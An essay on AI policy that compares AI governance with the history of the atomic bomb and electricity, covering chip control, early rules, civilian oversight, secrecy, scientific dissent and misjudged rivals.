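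Chips are the closest match to uranium because both are hard to make and a few suppliers can deny them to others. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that the United States had about ten times China's computing power for AI. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A thief who copies a finished model also gets the result of its training without owning the chips that trained it, whereas someone who stole the blueprints for a bomb would still have needed the plutonium.

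The pace of change is also very different. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from one week in November 2026, listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Zaidi and Dafoe add two differences that affect diplomacy. Extra nuclear weapons are worth little to a country that can already retaliate after a surprise attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops helping. Hiroshima also showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do. By contrast, people still argue about how much AI had to do with the strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 100 children.

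### Baruch, Schelling and electricity

Zaidi and Dafoe use the failure of the Baruch Plan to study how governments might agree to control a dangerous technology. They find that extreme proposals can become official policy after a shock, but support for them is often shallow. Some American officials backed international control of atomic energy because voters liked it, and expected to blame Moscow if the talks failed. The plan's designers also relied on denaturing, an unproven method of making reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing it with another form of the same element, and it did not work as they hoped. A treaty on AI that relied on an untested way of inspecting software could fail in the same way.

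Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues take a different warning from the Baruch Plan: rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Beijing would probably raise that objection to a treaty based on American control of chips. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* covers a wider range of history and finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is stronger evidence than the Baruch Plan's failure alone.

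Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling used such games to study nuclear threats. Kluth thinks that Washington and Moscow became fairly stable rivals later in the Cold War because they faced the same choice many times, but doubts that AI will change slowly enough for that to happen again.

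Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, prefer to compare AI with electricity. They call both general-purpose technologies because both spread through the whole economy, keep improving and become more useful as people redesign other things around them. They predict that such technologies change armed forces slowly and in many small ways, and that countries with strong civilian industries benefit most.

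Ding and Dafoe's historical cases support this. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore. Russia had excellent electric mines but few electrical firms or engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, poor equipment and weak encryption let the Germans learn the Russian army's marching orders. Ding and Dafoe also checked whether Russia was behind in everything, and found that it had kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills.

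By this comparison, AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The 2026 war in Iran makes that date look late, since Centcom was already using AI to help process about 1,000 targets in a day. But Ding and Dafoe could reply that one successful use of a technology, like the Russian mines, does not mean it has transformed an army. They also admit that electricity is a single case.

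Officials who compare AI to the bomb will look for one decisive project with a clear end point, while those who compare it to electricity will train technicians for decades and try to stay on good terms with industry. Electricity is the better guide for buying and adopting AI, because it matches AI on ownership, civilian value and number of users. The bomb is more useful for studying how a few people make dangerous decisions in secret, a process that depends less on the technology.

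### Do early rules last?

In August 1945 Truman ordered that only the president could release an atomic bomb, and that rule still applies 81 years later. The Manhattan Project also left behind institutions, including the national laboratories that now take part in the Genesis Mission. In AI, Directive 3000.09 has remained in force in some form since 2012.

Not every early rule on atomic weapons lasted. The bombs began in civilian custody, but presidents gave most of them to the armed forces within 15 years. AI rules can disappear much faster. Trump revoked or revised several of President Biden's requirements for AI developers in January 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee, and NSPM-11 cancelled the 2024 list of prohibited uses in less than two years.

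The difference may be that rules last when the people who could cancel them benefit from them. Every president has had a reason to keep the sole right to order a nuclear strike. Legal form does not explain the difference, because presidential control of the bomb also began as an executive order, whereas custody was in a statute. If the same holds for AI, the "any lawful use" clause could outlast Hegseth because it gives power to every later Secretary, while limits on surveillance or targeting will need Congress to protect them. This is a guess based on a handful of rules, and the lesson does not hold as a general claim.

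### Does civilian control bring caution?

Civilian control determines who makes a decision, and how cautious the decision is depends on what that person wants. Truman stopped the atomic bombing and later kept the bombs away from the armed forces. But the Joint Chiefs asked for less than Senator McMahon did on the hydrogen bomb, and a civilian commission built up the arsenal. On AI in 2026, a civilian Secretary is pressing for speed while Adm. Bradley urges care.

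Truman's most effective precaution, storing the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the bombs, would also be difficult to copy. Once a ministry has a working model on its own network, it can use the model without anyone else's help. A civilian body could keep the model in its own data centre and cut off access, but a ministry would object to relying on a model that outsiders could shut off in wartime. NSPM-11 contains the same objection to relying on suppliers.

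Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful on a related point, the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed that a president should need someone else's agreement to use nuclear weapons first. The unelected heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people when they release a model. The argument for requiring a second person's agreement is stronger than the one for trusting civilians.

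### Does secrecy weaken oversight?

In January 1946 American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. None of the intended bases had the pits needed to load the bombs into aircraft. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Joint Chiefs formally complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them, so secrecy was hindering checks inside the government as well as outside it.

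Secrecy did not always have this effect. Oppenheimer's advisory committee worked in secret in 1949 and still gave Truman an independent argument against the hydrogen bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that private talks can help rivals cooperate when their publics would punish any concession, as in President Nixon's approach to China.

AI is more open to outside study than the bomb was. University researchers can buy access to a commercial model and test how it behaves in a crisis game, while nobody outside the government could experiment with plutonium. But they cannot see which targets a commander approved, how long the review took or what the Barrier Removal Board waived. This lesson therefore applies to the military use of AI, though not to everything about the technology. One possible remedy, based on the example of the 1949 committee, is to let independent people with clearances read the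 files and report to someone who can act.

### Does expert dissent fail once a programme has momentum?

Szilard's petition did not reach Truman, and the 1949 advisers were overruled. After Oppenheimer confessed his guilt over the bomb in October 1945, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) writes that the atomic scientists saw the dangers but felt powerless to impose limits. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) writes that AI developers today give similar reasons for continuing. He concludes that superintelligent AI is "extremely likely" to follow if it is possible, but one case cannot support that much confidence.

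The defeat of the May–Johnson bill counts against the lesson that scientists have little influence once a programme has momentum, because the atomic programme had more momentum in late 1945 than ever before. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence. Both lessons can be right, because the scientists had much more influence once they could speak publicly. Even then, they changed who ran the programme, but it continued.

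Today's dissenters have more power than Szilard, who could not withhold the bomb, because some of them run the AI companies. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has published a second essay calling for a slower pace, with a plan for legislation and steps his company has already taken. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers, and a company with new shareholders has a strong reason to keep building. Dissent is therefore likely to affect rules more than the pace of development, unless several companies act together or Congress makes them.

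### Do leaders misjudge their rivals?

American officials overestimated Germany's atomic programme and then underestimated the Soviet one. In December 1945 Groves claimed that an Allied buying agency controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. But Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate that the Soviet economy produced about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in a single year, so Stalin could afford a bomb if he wanted one badly enough. The American public overestimated the Soviet programme. In October 1947, about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

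Some scientists were about right when they warned in 1944 and 1945 that the Soviet Union could have a bomb within a few years, but secrecy rules helped Groves keep such views out of the debate. The forecasting error came partly from limits on who could take part in that debate, and a government can change those limits.

Outsiders can judge a rival's released AI models by running them, and Chinese companies often publish theirs. Transformer put the American lead at about seven months in April 2026. In 2024, the US-China commission had described the two countries as "neck and neck" across important technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. These judgments cover different things, so neither disproves the other.

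The lesson still applies to unreleased models and military uses, which foreigners cannot test. It gives a Secretary reason to ask how old an estimate is and who had a chance to dispute it. By December, Transformer's estimate of a seven-month lead was about eight months old. The lesson gives no reason to assume that China is ahead, because the errors in the atomic case went in both directions.
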